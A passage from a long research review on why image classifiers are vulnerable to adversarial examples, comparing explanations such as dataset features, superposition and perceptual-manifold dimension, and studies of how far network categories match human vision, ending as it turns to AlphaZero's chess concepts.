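Crawford and colleagues turned Nakkiran's construction into a measurement that anyone can apply to an existing attack. They train four more networks with the same design and procedure as the attacked one but different random starts, and average their outputs. Then they compare this average for the original photograph and for the altered one, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. Confident networks produce larger distances, so the result needs a yardstick:

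JS_Δ = (distance between the average outputs for the original and the altered photograph) ÷ (typical distance between genuine photographs of the two classes)

Suppose the attacker turns "cat" into "deer". A score of 1 means the four networks respond to the alteration as strongly as they would to a real deer in the cat's place. A score near 0 means they hardly respond, so the alteration exploits a weakness of the attacked network alone. Crawford and colleagues call this an adversarial bug.

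To check that low and high scores pick out different things, the researchers applied mirror images, crops, small rotations and colour shifts, which engineers routinely use in training. A network trained with these changes should rely on patterns that survive them. After the changes, pictures altered by an ordinary attack kept their target label 95.1% of the time. For pictures altered by Nakkiran's method, the attacked network went back to the true label 85.7% of the time. The researchers also confirmed that pictures altered by Nakkiran's method teach a new network very little. Accuracy on normal photographs was 11.3% after training on the random-label version and 7.8% on the shifted-label version.

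The share of bugs depends heavily on how much the attacker may change the image. This table gives the percentage of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks that scored below 0.10.

| Largest change to a pixel value | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
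| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

Weak attacks on an ordinary network mostly find bugs, while stronger ones almost always change patterns that the retrained networks also respond to. The trend was similar for photographs of house numbers, where bugs fell from 34.7% of successful attacks at a strength of 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255. The exact shares are only a rough guide. With a cut-off of 0.01 instead of 0.10, only 23.1% of the weakest attacks on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network count as bugs, and Crawford and colleagues expect a continuum between bugs and shared patterns.

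Sharpness-aware minimisation provides better evidence that there are two weaknesses, because it affects only one of them. This training method looks for network weights that can be changed slightly without doing much harm. It cut the share of bugs at 3/255 from 39.6% to 16.2%. But the smallest change that would manipulate the shared patterns stayed at about 0.013 per pixel value, while adversarial training raised it to 0.051. If all adversarial examples had one cause, a method that removes many of the bugs should also have made the shared patterns harder to manipulate.

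The same measurements help explain why the shifted-label experiment worked so well. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, an alteration needs an average Euclidean size of about 0.38 to manipulate the shared patterns. Ilyas and colleagues allowed alterations of up to 0.5, so the attack could manipulate those patterns in most pictures.

However, the metric counts anything the retrained networks have in common as a pattern in the data. The networks also share a design, a training procedure and a task, and a weakness that comes from any of these would get a high score too.

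### Learners that never see a label

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) varied the training task. They used ordinary supervised training, in which the network learns to predict labels, and three methods that need no labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for two distorted versions of one photograph and different outputs for different photographs. Masked-image learning trains it to fill in hidden patches of a photograph, and diffusion learning trains it to remove added noise.

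For each of four training methods, Li and colleagues trained three networks: one on natural CIFAR-10 photographs, one on images meant to contain only useful robust features, and one on images meant to contain only useful non-robust features. They had made both altered sets with supervised networks, following Ilyas and colleagues. They then trained a linear probe to predict the class from each network's outputs, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with natural photographs. The overall score for each kind of feature is its lowest ratio across the four methods.

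Robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust ones 0.307. Under supervised training alone, the scores are almost equal, at 0.854 and 0.823, in figures that Li and colleagues take from the original study. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one style of learning. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone plants in training images so that a network will associate it with a class.

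The backdoor comparison goes too far. Somebody has to plant a backdoor, whereas the patterns in the shifted-label experiment predicted the classes of photographs that nobody had altered. A useless feature would also score lower than 0.307, since guessing would give between 0.1 and 0.2 for any method that classifies at least half the natural photographs correctly. The design favours robust features. In the non-robust images, everything visible comes from another, randomly chosen photograph, and the pattern that matches the label is very faint. Learning that pattern helps a supervised network, because the label depends on it. It barely helps a network that fills in missing patches, because nearly all of its errors concern what is visible. That network's failure therefore does not prove that the pattern is absent from the data.

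Still, the result limits what we can conclude from the agreement among supervised classifiers. In the reverse experiment, Li and colleagues extracted non-robust features from a contrastive network and trained new networks on them. A new contrastive network reached 60.02% accuracy, but a supervised one reached only 18.71%, and the masked-image and diffusion networks reached at most 13.66%. Each style of learning seems to have its own fragile patterns. Adversarial examples also transferred well between supervised networks of different designs, but poorly between networks trained with different styles of learning, even when the design was the same.

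Some of this poor transfer comes from the way the attacks work. An attack on the contrastive objective only lowered the accuracy of a classifier built on a contrastive network from 78.51% to 70.31%. When Li and colleagues simplified the attack to push the network's internal response to the altered picture away from its response to the original, accuracy fell to 33.20%. An attack aimed directly at a supervised classifier's labels reduced that classifier's accuracy to 0.78%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the separation between styles of learning "is not absolute".

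Li and colleagues also argued that robust features alone are not enough to make a network robust. Crawford and colleagues found non-robust features in the supposedly robust images, which counters this argument but not the finding that fragile patterns help supervised learners most.

The contrast between 0.791 and 0.307 is rather encouraging for the convergence claim. The features that persist when the task changes are mostly the robust ones, which also tend to look meaningful to people.

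### Interference between stored features

An alteration might also work without containing any hidden deer pattern. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, put the blame on the way networks store their features. If a network stores more features than it has dimensions, the directions that represent them cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. The strength that the network reads for feature j is then

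aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all other features i

where aᵢ is how strongly feature i is present and vᵢ · vⱼ is the overlap between the two directions.

If 100 features are spread evenly over 20 dimensions, the overlap between two of them is typically about 0.2, positive or negative. An ordinary image activates only a few features, so there is little interference and the network can learn a threshold that ignores it. An attacker can instead choose one feature and nudge each of the other 99 by 0.05, up if its overlap with the chosen feature is positive and down if it is negative. The reading for the chosen feature then rises by 99 × 0.05 × 0.2, or about 1, as much as if that feature were fully present, even though the attacker has not changed it directly. The alteration would look like noise to people because it consists of tiny amounts of many unrelated features, and the errors can build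 up from one layer to the next.

Gorton and Lewis tested this in a toy model of the same size, which is trained to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. When features rarely appear together, the model can store more than 20. They varied how often features were present across 30 models, and vulnerability to attack rose with the number of features stored per dimension, except for a dip where the model arranges its features in opposite pairs. They also tested the reverse direction and found that adversarial training made the models store fewer features per dimension. Many of these models were more robust than the lower number alone would explain, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter too.

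Nobody knows the full list of features in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis had to measure superposition indirectly. They used versions of ResNet18 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against attacks of different sizes. For each version, they fitted a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct the first one's activations from a small number of active features. The reconstruction should be worse when more features are packed together, and it was better for the more robust networks. Adversarial images also activated more of the autoencoder's features than clean images did. In the last stage of ResNet18, the count rose from about 126 to 351 under a strong attack, although a weaker, one-step attack barely changed it.

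They admit they cannot manipulate superposition in a real network, so they can't say how much of the network's vulnerability it causes. The ResNet18 result is also what Ilyas and colleagues would expect. If adversarial training makes a network drop its fragile features, it has fewer features left to store, and superposition falls as a by-product.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) partly overcame this obstacle in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They inserted a narrow layer just before an image classifier's final output, which forces the directions for the classes to overlap. When the layer had two dimensions for CIFAR-10's ten classes, the overlaps predicted the form of successful attacks, with a correlation of 0.89 between prediction and attack. For example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse"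 and raised the one for "ship", as predicted. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16, but attacks still succeeded. Interference between classes is therefore enough to make a network vulnerable, but Stevinson and colleagues don't claim that it is necessary.

Their toy experiments also suggest why different networks might share a weakness. They trained pairs of small networks to fit seven classes into two dimensions. When the inputs were statistically independent, each network arranged the classes in its own way, and only 5% of attacks on one worked on the other. When correlations in the data forced both networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% of attacks transferred. An attack can therefore transfer even though it exploits interference, and the Crawford metric would score it as a pattern in the data. In a sense the pattern belongs to both, because the network crowds the classes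 together and the data determine which classes end up next to each other.

### Do single neurons mix unrelated concepts?

New work on neurons challenges the superposition account. The best-known evidence for that account is a neuron that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread such cases. Much of the field's evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image classifier. Cammarata attributes the apparently jumbled neurons in its last layer to flaws in the network's architecture, made worse by weak tools for studying it. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in the model's size or training data, Cammarata found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

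The other recent evidence comes from language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of a sparse autoencoder. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) examined both what activates a neuron and what the neuron contributes to the output. One neuron in the study responds to seemingly unrelated prompts about the Gospels and about the password-cracking program John the Ripper, and it promotes the word "John" in both cases. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

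Cammarata's colleagues gave more technical evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Lewis, a co-author of the superposition paper, also helped write. They kept only the most active 7.8% of neurons in selected parts of one language model, and its prediction error rose by just 2.9%. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the same limit on added error to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

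If Cammarata is right about InceptionV1, superposition loses its most famous evidence in image classifiers. But these findings concern ordinary inputs, on which the superposition account also predicts little interference, so they don't refute Gorton and Lewis. An attacker looks for combinations of features that ordinary inputs never produce. Some overlap is also unavoidable in some networks. Stevinson and colleagues point out that ResNet-18 distinguishes ImageNet's 1,000 classes using 512 dimensions, so the class directions can't all be at right angles, however cleanly individual neurons represent features. This argument doesn't apply to CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes.

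### Fragments of things people do see

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, proposed that many fragile patterns are small pieces of features that people use, rather than quirks or something foreign to human vision. The texture of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers might predict the class very well yet be small enough for an attacker to add or erase unnoticed. Such a fragment would look like noise when spread on its own over a picture of something else. The alternative is that the patterns are artefacts of the dataset with no connection to anything people see in the animal.

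To tell these apart, Springer and colleagues trained networks on the random-label and shifted-label sets, so that the networks would learn fragile patterns. They then tested them on photographs rebuilt with an adversarially trained network, in which only robust features should match the class. A network that had learned only artefacts should do no better than chance on these photographs. The shifted-label network should do worse than chance, since it had learned to associate the visible features with the wrong classes.

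The shifted-label network did better than chance. On CIFAR-10 (where guessing gives 10%), it scored between 11.1% and 14.3% on the rebuilt photographs, depending on the robustness of the network used to rebuild them, and 21.9% on normal ones. On the nine-class version of ImageNet (where guessing gives about 11%), it scored between 21.8% and 24.4% on the rebuilt photographs and 38.3% on normal ones. So on the rebuilt photographs it kept about a tenth to a third of its advantage over guessing for CIFAR-10, and two-fifths to a half for ImageNet. Springer and colleagues regard these figures as a lower bound, because the misleading visible features lower the score.

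This inference depends on the rebuilt photographs containing only robust features, and work by Crawford and colleagues suggests that they don't. Some unconnected artefacts may have survived the rebuilding and helped the network. Crawford and colleagues conclude, closer to Springer's view, that robust features are partly built out of useful non-robust ones, which is why nobody has managed to put robust features into a dataset without non-robust ones. The scores fit both explanations, and the CIFAR-10 margins are small.

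Springer and colleagues also asked which features different networks have in common. They rebuilt test photographs to match one network's internal responses, then tested a second, ordinarily trained network on them. The second network classified 58.3% correctly when the first was also ordinarily trained, and 79.9% when the first had undergone very mild adversarial training. With stronger adversarial training, the figure fell to 56.3%. Networks thus share slightly robust features the most, and share the most fragile features much less.

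Attacks behaved the same way. Those designed to produce a particular wrong answer rarely transferred from an ordinary network to networks of other designs, but they transferred much more often when the source network was slightly robust. Nakkiran's ordinary Euclidean attacks transferred 82.5% of the time, but to a retrained network of the same design. The attacks also differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it gives some support to the worry that the Crawford metric, which also uses retrained copies of one design, overstates how much belongs to the data.

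### How much each account explains

Any account has to explain why a network trained on altered cat images labelled "deer" recognises real deer. Quirks of a single network cannot explain this, because Nakkiran's alterations consist almost entirely of such quirks, and training on them does not teach a network to recognise real images. These quirks account for many successful attacks at the smallest alteration sizes, but for almost none of those on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255.

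Superposition might explain how a new network can learn from the alterations. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the alterations "encode interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits". But they don't test this, and it isn't obvious why a new network should learn from another network's interference when the visible cues predict the training labels just as well. In a classifier with as many dimensions as classes, overlap between class directions accounts for less than 3% of the variation in how attacks affect the other classes (a correlation of 0.16). Interference among features in earlier layers could add to this, but nobody has measured how much.

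Patterns in the data therefore remain the best explanation of the shifted-label result and of most attacks that are not extremely weak. But these patterns are less universal than "in the data" suggests, because supervised networks learn them far more readily than networks trained on other tasks do. If Springer and colleagues are right, an appreciable part of what looks foreign in these patterns is made up of features people recognize, such as whiskers and noses.

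## How far do networks' categories differ from people's, and does robust training close the gap?

Springer and colleagues propose that fragile patterns are partly fragments of features such as whiskers and noses. If so, people may respond to them too, though more weakly than networks do, and an alteration designed to make a network answer "dog" should push human judgments slightly towards "dog". If human vision doesn't respond to the patterns at all, the alteration should only degrade the image.

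### Alterations that also sway people

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested 38 people to see whether images altered to fool networks also mislead humans. They altered photographs to fool ten networks at once, after giving each network an extra first layer that blurs images roughly as the eye does. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps, which is noticeable but seldom misleads people with unlimited time to look. Participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns to cut short further processing, and then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

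People make more mistakes with any degraded picture, so the researchers also showed photographs with the same alteration flipped upside down. The flipped alteration contains just as much noise, but it changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. Participants did up to three sets of trials: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. In 61 of the 91 comparisons, a participant was less accurate with the upright alteration than with the flipped one. In a further test, neither label was right; participants might have to call an aeroplane altered towards "dog" either a cat or a dog. In all three sets, they picked the label the image had been altered towards more than half the time.

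Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) appear to report the same data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They put the rise in errors over the flipped control at 4 to 9 percentage points (a standardised effect of 0.66, which psychologists usually call medium-sized). They warn that some of the rise may come from alterations that happen to cover important parts of the animal. Other participants did the cat-and-dog task without a time limit and still made more errors with the upright alteration, 13.5% against 8.9%.

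Their newer experiments used neither brief flashes nor heavy alterations. In the most telling one, 389 participants looked for as long as they liked at two versions of the same photograph, for instance of an omelette, with one version altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials they were asked which version looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. On average, participants chose the version that the networks favoured in about 55% to 57% of trials. A general loss of image quality can't explain this preference, because it reversed with the question.

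The effect on people persisted but was small when no pixel value could change by more than two steps. Participants agreed with the networks 52% of the time (a standardised effect of 0.18), while a network that had played no part in making the alterations agreed 85.3% of the time. Some participants were probably not paying attention, which pulls the human figure towards the 50% expected from guessing, but this can't explain much of the gap between 52% and 85.3%.

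Both teams attacked several networks at once, which favours patterns that the networks share over quirks of any one network. Elsayed and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of a cat that looked more like a dog as they increased the number of networks from one to ten. Veerabadran and colleagues also compared alterations made with two kinds of network. Participants preferred those from the network that relied more on shape, whose alterations tended to follow the edges of objects. The preference correlated weakly (0.16) with the strength of these edges. This is roughly what one would expect if the patterns include fragments of visible features.

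People can therefore see many of these patterns, so "imperceptible" is too strong a word for them. Human and machine vision differ here largely in how much weight they give the patterns. A person looking at the omelette still sees an omelette, while the network's answer changes completely.

### Guessing a network's label

Attackers can also build adversarial images from scratch, without starting from a photograph. The result can be a pattern, such as an orange curve or a field of coloured static, that a network confidently labels as an object. These "fooling images" concern a different question, which is how wide a range of images a network puts in a category.

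Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people such patterns and asked them to guess the network's label. Given a choice between that label and a random one, participants agreed with the network 74% of the time. When they chose from 48 labels, 88% of them beat chance. When they were asked "What is this?" instead of being asked to guess the network's label, 90% beat chance.

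The last two figures count people, not answers. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020), a critical reply, the researchers point out that someone who matched the network on 2 of 48 images counted as agreeing with it. By this measure, they calculate, 45% of blindfolded participants would agree with the network. None of the 335 participants in the two 48-label experiments matched it on even half the images. The reply recalculates the average agreement for each experiment:

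| What participants saw | Number of options | Average agreement with the network | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, network's label or a random one | 2 | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images, network's first or second choice | 2 | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images, guess the machine's label | 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images, "What is this?" | 48 | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Images resembling television static | 8 | 29.0% | 12.5% |
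| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch | 2 | 73.5% | 50% |
| Rendered objects with an altered texture | 2 | 59.6% | 50% |

Agreement is above chance throughout, but much of it seems to come from educated guesses. One of the fooling images is a fluorescent orange curve that the network labels "volcano". A participant choosing between "volcano" and three random labels can pick the network's label from the colour alone. Dujmović and colleagues took ten such images and offered alternatives that also fit what people see, in this case "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement was 28.5% with these alternatives and 49.8% with random ones, where guessing would give 25%. The network's thousand labels included all of these alternatives, and its confidence in its own label was still above 99%.

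Participants also matched new static-like images, made with a standard attack, to the network's labels no better than chance. Choosing fooling images on which at least nine of ten networks agreed did not help. With well-matched alternatives, agreement between people and networks fell slightly below chance, although people agreed somewhat more with each other.

Zhou and Firestone had anticipated part of this, noting that a person can say a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one, while an image classifier has to pick the best label on its list. They also suspect that people miss the faintest alterations because human eyesight is limited, whatever concepts people have. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the same algorithm produced some fooling images that people could match to the label and others that they couldn't, and that some attacks change only an object's colour or pose, which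 anyone can see. The forced-choice objection is harder to answer, and it applies to any study that feeds noise to a classifier.

### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training was meant to make networks secure, but it also seems to make them more like people. The first evidence came from work on images, including *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). Image changes designed to alter a robust network's answer appeared to show people some features of the new class, whereas those designed for an ordinary network look like noise.

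Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested whether photographs altered using networks changed how 119 people categorized them. Each alteration stayed within a Euclidean distance of 30 from the original. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine animal categories. Alterations made with an ordinary network had almost no effect, while those made with an adversarially trained network changed the answer about 90% of the time. When the alterations were aimed at a particular category, participants chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Blending in a real photograph of the target animal, within the same limit, had no measurable effect.

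The alterations are small compared with the distance between two typical photographs, which is about 130, but large compared with an ordinary attack. Spread evenly, a distance of 30 changes each pixel value by about 20 brightness steps, against a little over two for the strongest Euclidean attack that Ilyas and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10. The limit is also ten times the one used in the network's training. So people are not fooled by the tiny changes that fool ordinary networks. The experiment does show that a robust network can determine, without any data on human judgments, how to turn a dog into something that most people call a cat. However, changing people's answers still took about twice as large an alteration as changing a second robust network's.

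A network might respond to everything that matters to people but still ignore differences that people find enormous. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues looked for such differences in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). A model metamer is an image that differs from a photograph but produces nearly the same activations at a chosen stage of a network. To make one, they started from noise and adjusted the pixels until the activations matched. Every later stage then matches too, so the network gives the metamer the same label as the photograph. If people ignore the same differences, they should also recognise the same object in both.

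For ten ordinary image networks, the accuracy of participants choosing among 16 categories fell close to chance when the metamer matched only the network's last stages. Many of these images look like noise. Networks trained without labels did no better, which suggests that labels are not the cause. Training on images with scrambled textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, didn't help either. Two speech-recognition networks had the same problem, and their metamers sounded like noise to listeners.

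Adversarial training made the metamers more recognisable to people in every image network tested. Training on random changes of the same size did not, so the benefit comes from searching for the most harmful change. People still recognised the late-stage metamers much less well than the original photographs.

Greater robustness did not reliably make networks' metamers more recognisable. Across 26 image networks, robustness correlated with the recognisability of metamers at 0.73, but most of that correlation came from the difference between networks with adversarial training and those without. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified networks that resisted attack equally well, and one network's metamers were far more recognisable than the other's. Adversarial training moves a network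 towards human vision, but the added robustness may not be the cause.

### Everything a network would call a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, asked how large a network's categories are. For each class c, they define the network's perceptual manifold as the set of all possible images that it assigns to the class with more than 90% confidence:

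PM = {x in [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9}

D is the number of pixel values, 3,072 for CIFAR-10, and each value lies between 0 and 1. The set includes photographs of cats that the network classifies with high confidence, and any other inputs it classifies with equal confidence.

Nobody can list all of these images, so the researchers drew samples. They started from an image of pure noise, changed every pixel value slightly in the direction that most raised the network's confidence in "cat", and reset any value outside the permitted range to the nearest limit. They repeated this until the confidence passed 90%, saved the image, and began again with new noise, up to a million times.

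To measure how widely the samples spread, they used the participation ratio:

d = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

where λⱼ is the variance of the samples along the j-th of D perpendicular directions. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. If they vary in three directions with variances of 4, 1 and 1, it is 36/18, or 2, because one direction dominates.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, with 94.78% accuracy on normal photographs and 0% under attack, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For real photographs of any one class, it was about 10. A second method, which estimates dimension from the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. The gap was wider on ImageNet, with over 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions for the network and about 20 for the photographs.

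Salvatore and colleagues call this exponential misalignment. Doubling the width of a set doubles its volume in one dimension but multiplies it by 2³⁰⁶⁰ in 3,060 dimensions, so a difference in dimension can mean an enormous difference in the number of images. They think this misalignment is why adversarial examples exist. If the network's "cat" set extends in nearly every direction, any picture of a dog will be close to it. In a simplified model where the set is an ellipsoid, each dimension the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6 on average to its squared distance from a random image. The squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one that extends in every direction.

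The theory predicts that more robust networks have lower-dimensional categories, and this held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, though nobody had trained them to reduce the dimension. Random images were also further from the lower-dimensional categories. But even the most robust networks had an average ratio of about 250, and the directions in which their samples varied matched those of natural photographs hardly better than chance.

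Most of the samples look like noise. A few do not:

| Accuracy under attack | Participation ratio | What the samples look like |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | About 3,060 | Noise |
| 43.2% | From 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | Nothing recognisable |
| 60.0% | 289 (horse) and 307 (dog) | A recognisable horse and dog |
| 71.1% | 80 (deer), 133 (dog) and 140 (horse) | A recognisable deer, dog and horse |

The last two rows give only the classes with recognisable samples, which are among the lowest-dimensional in each network. The researchers judged the pictures themselves and did not test them on participants. Still, a search that starts from noise and ends with a visible deer is striking, because the network is the only part of the procedure that favours natural-looking images.

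### How fair is the comparison?

The comparison measures everything the network would accept, found by searching the whole space of images, but for people it measures only photographs that somebody took, which are a small part of what people would accept. People also recognise cats in drawings, in negatives and through heavy grain, and nobody has measured the spread of all those images.

A rough calculation suggests how much this could matter. Suppose photographs of cats vary equally in ten directions. Adding independent noise to every pixel value, with a total variance equal to that of the photographs, raises the participation ratio from 10 to about 40, even without including any drawings. People can often see through noise of this strength, at least in larger pictures. This hardly matters for ordinary networks, since no person would accept their noise images as cats. But for the most robust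 networks, the gap between 250 and 10 may be several times too large.

The starting point of the search also matters. A very slight change to a noise image is enough to make an ordinary network confident that it shows a cat, so the samples are nearly the same noise images that the search began with. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, so the figure of 3,060 mostly reflects how almost any noise image is close to one that the network confidently labels "cat". This is a real difference from people, but it nearly restates the network's vulnerability and so can't do much to explain that vulnerability. Starting from noise also produces part of the correlation with robustness, because a robust network needs a larger change before it becomes confident, and less of the starting noise remains.

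Salvatore and colleagues argue that reliance on non-robust features cannot be the full explanation, because robust networks not only ignore certain features but compress the entire set. This argument is weaker if the measured compression partly results from how far the search has to travel.

The 90% threshold is also a problem because robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about the CIFAR-10 photographs they classify correctly. Their "cat" sets therefore exclude many real cats that they recognise. The problem is worse in a further experiment with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. The experiment required a similarity of 0.6 between image and caption, but real photographs usually reach only about 0.3 with a simple caption. Salvatore and colleagues found that the sets of images meeting this threshold had more than 135,000 dimensions for ordinary captions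 and about as many for a string of gibberish. CLIP rates these images as fitting the caption better than any normal photograph does, so they may be poor evidence of how it handles photographs.

A CIFAR-10 classifier must assign one of ten labels to every image, and its training never included noise. Its confident answers on noise show that its categories don't match people's on every possible image, but don't show whether they also differ on images that contain some kind of object.

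### Images built to split robust networks

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (November 2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with object-like images. They took four of the more robust ImageNet networks, two convolutional networks and two transformers, which classify 71% to 80% of normal photographs correctly. For each pair of networks, they searched for images on which the two confidently disagree.

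The search did not adjust pixels directly. It adjusted 130 numbers that control BigGAN, a network trained to generate photographs, so that the results would contain object-like forms. For two chosen classes A and B, it looked for an image x that minimises

−log p₁(A | x) − log p₂(B | x)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks assign. The sum is small only if the first network is sure of A and the second is sure of B. One image might be a lion to one network and a golden retriever to the other. There are six pairs of networks and 56 ordered pairs of classes, and the researchers kept the three most divisive images for each combination, which makes 1,008.

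Sixty participants then judged 168 images each, so every image got ten judgments. They chose between the two networks' labels, without knowing where the labels came from, and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

In the main result, the networks agreed with people at the level of chance (51.3%, 50.8%, 49.3% and 48.6% of the time), whereas the majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. But the four network figures had to average 50%, whatever the networks were like. Participants chose between only two labels, and each of the two networks had picked one of them, so every answer agreed with one network and disagreed with the other.

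Agreement also stayed near 50% on images where all ten participants gave the same answer and on trials where participants were certain. These results don't strengthen the main finding, because exactly one network of the pair was still right each time, so the same arithmetic applies.

The design did leave open how agreement would be divided among the networks. A network that categorised images much as people do could have won nearly all its contests. Reznik and colleagues simulated this by generating artificial human answers from each network's preferences in turn, and the favoured network scored between 85.5% and 87.9%. No network came near that with real human answers. The result rules out one clearly human-like network among three poor ones, but it doesn't measure how far the four are from people, because the search looks for images on which networks disagree. Even if two networks each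 matched human judgments on 99% of possible images, one of them would be wrong on every image the search found.

Agreement was a little higher on a measure that also uses confidence. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation, the two convolutional networks scored 0.10 and 0.15. The two transformers' scores did not differ significantly from zero.

The stronger evidence comes from testing networks on images they were not used to make. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 other robust ImageNet networks on all 1,008 images, and each of the original four on the images built to split the other three. In these tests, the average did not have to be 50%.

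| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Each of the four networks and people, on images built to split that network from another | 48.6–51.3% |
| Each of the four networks and people, on images built without that network | 64.6–72.0% |
| Each of the 17 other networks and people | 60.7–73.2%, average 67.3% |
| Pairs of the 17 other networks | Average 67.2% |
| Pairs of people | Average 81.3% |

The 17 networks agree with people well above chance, but 14 percentage points less often than people agree with each other. Guessing would give 50% agreement, so the networks exceed chance by a little over half as much as people do. Ambiguous pictures alone can't explain this gap, because the participants saw the same pictures.

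The size of the gap between robust networks and people probably depends on how the researchers chose the images. They selected images to make robust networks disagree, and the other 17 networks are of broadly similar kinds, so they may share some of the same weaknesses. Nobody selected images to make people disagree, and Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that individual observers may have blind spots of their own, which are hard to find because no one can run the same search on a person's brain. The gap would presumably be much smaller on everyday photographs.

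As with the metamers, greater robustness did not go with greater human likeness. Across the 17 networks, agreement with people did not correlate significantly with size, normal accuracy or accuracy under attack. Salvatore and colleagues did find a steady trend, but their networks ranged from 0% to more than 70% accuracy under attack, and they measured dimension instead of human judgments. This probably means that adversarial training brings one substantial gain and that further progress on the usual robustness tests adds little.

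Reznik and colleagues' explanation is that adversarial training only requires a network to keep its answer within a small distance of each training photograph. It gives no direct guidance on where the boundaries between categories should be further away. A person has no trouble with an odd, half-formed animal far from any photograph, but each network has to extrapolate. Reznik and colleagues suggest training classifiers to model what the images of each class look like, instead of only how to tell the classes apart. On small images, earlier classifiers of this kind predicted human judgments better than ordinary ones, but nobody has yet tested the idea with this method on ImageNet.

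Robust training therefore narrows the gap without closing it, which is evidence against total overlap. It is less clear that the remaining gap contains categories that machines share and people lack. If it did, the 17 networks should agree with each other more than with people, but agreement is 67.2% among networks and 67.3% between networks and people. The first figure may be lower because the images were selected to split networks, but the metamers suggest the same thing. Feather and colleagues found that when people could not recognise one network's metamers, other networks usually could not either. Much of what separates a network from people also separates it from other networks, so it looks less like a concept machines share than a result of how that network happened to resolve what its training left open.

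## Can grandmasters learn the chess concepts that only AlphaZero has?

The image classifiers in these experiments learned from photographs people took, and most also learned from labels people chose. AlphaZero learned chess without human games and plays far better than any person, so it is a natural place to look for concepts that people lack.

### Human concepts in a self-taught network

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move and a forecast of the result. The search uses the network to try out continuations before AlphaZero chooses a move. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) examined the network without the search. They assembled a long list of human chess concepts that a computer can calculate. Some came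 from the scoring function of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, and they programmed another 116 themselves. The simplest concepts record facts such as whether a player still has both bishops, while others score how safe a king is or how freely the pieces can move.

For each concept, they fitted linear probes to the trained network using up to 100,000 positions from human games, then tested the probes on new positions. They also fitted probes to the raw board and to an untrained network. If probes score well only on the trained network, training has made the concept easier to read from the network.

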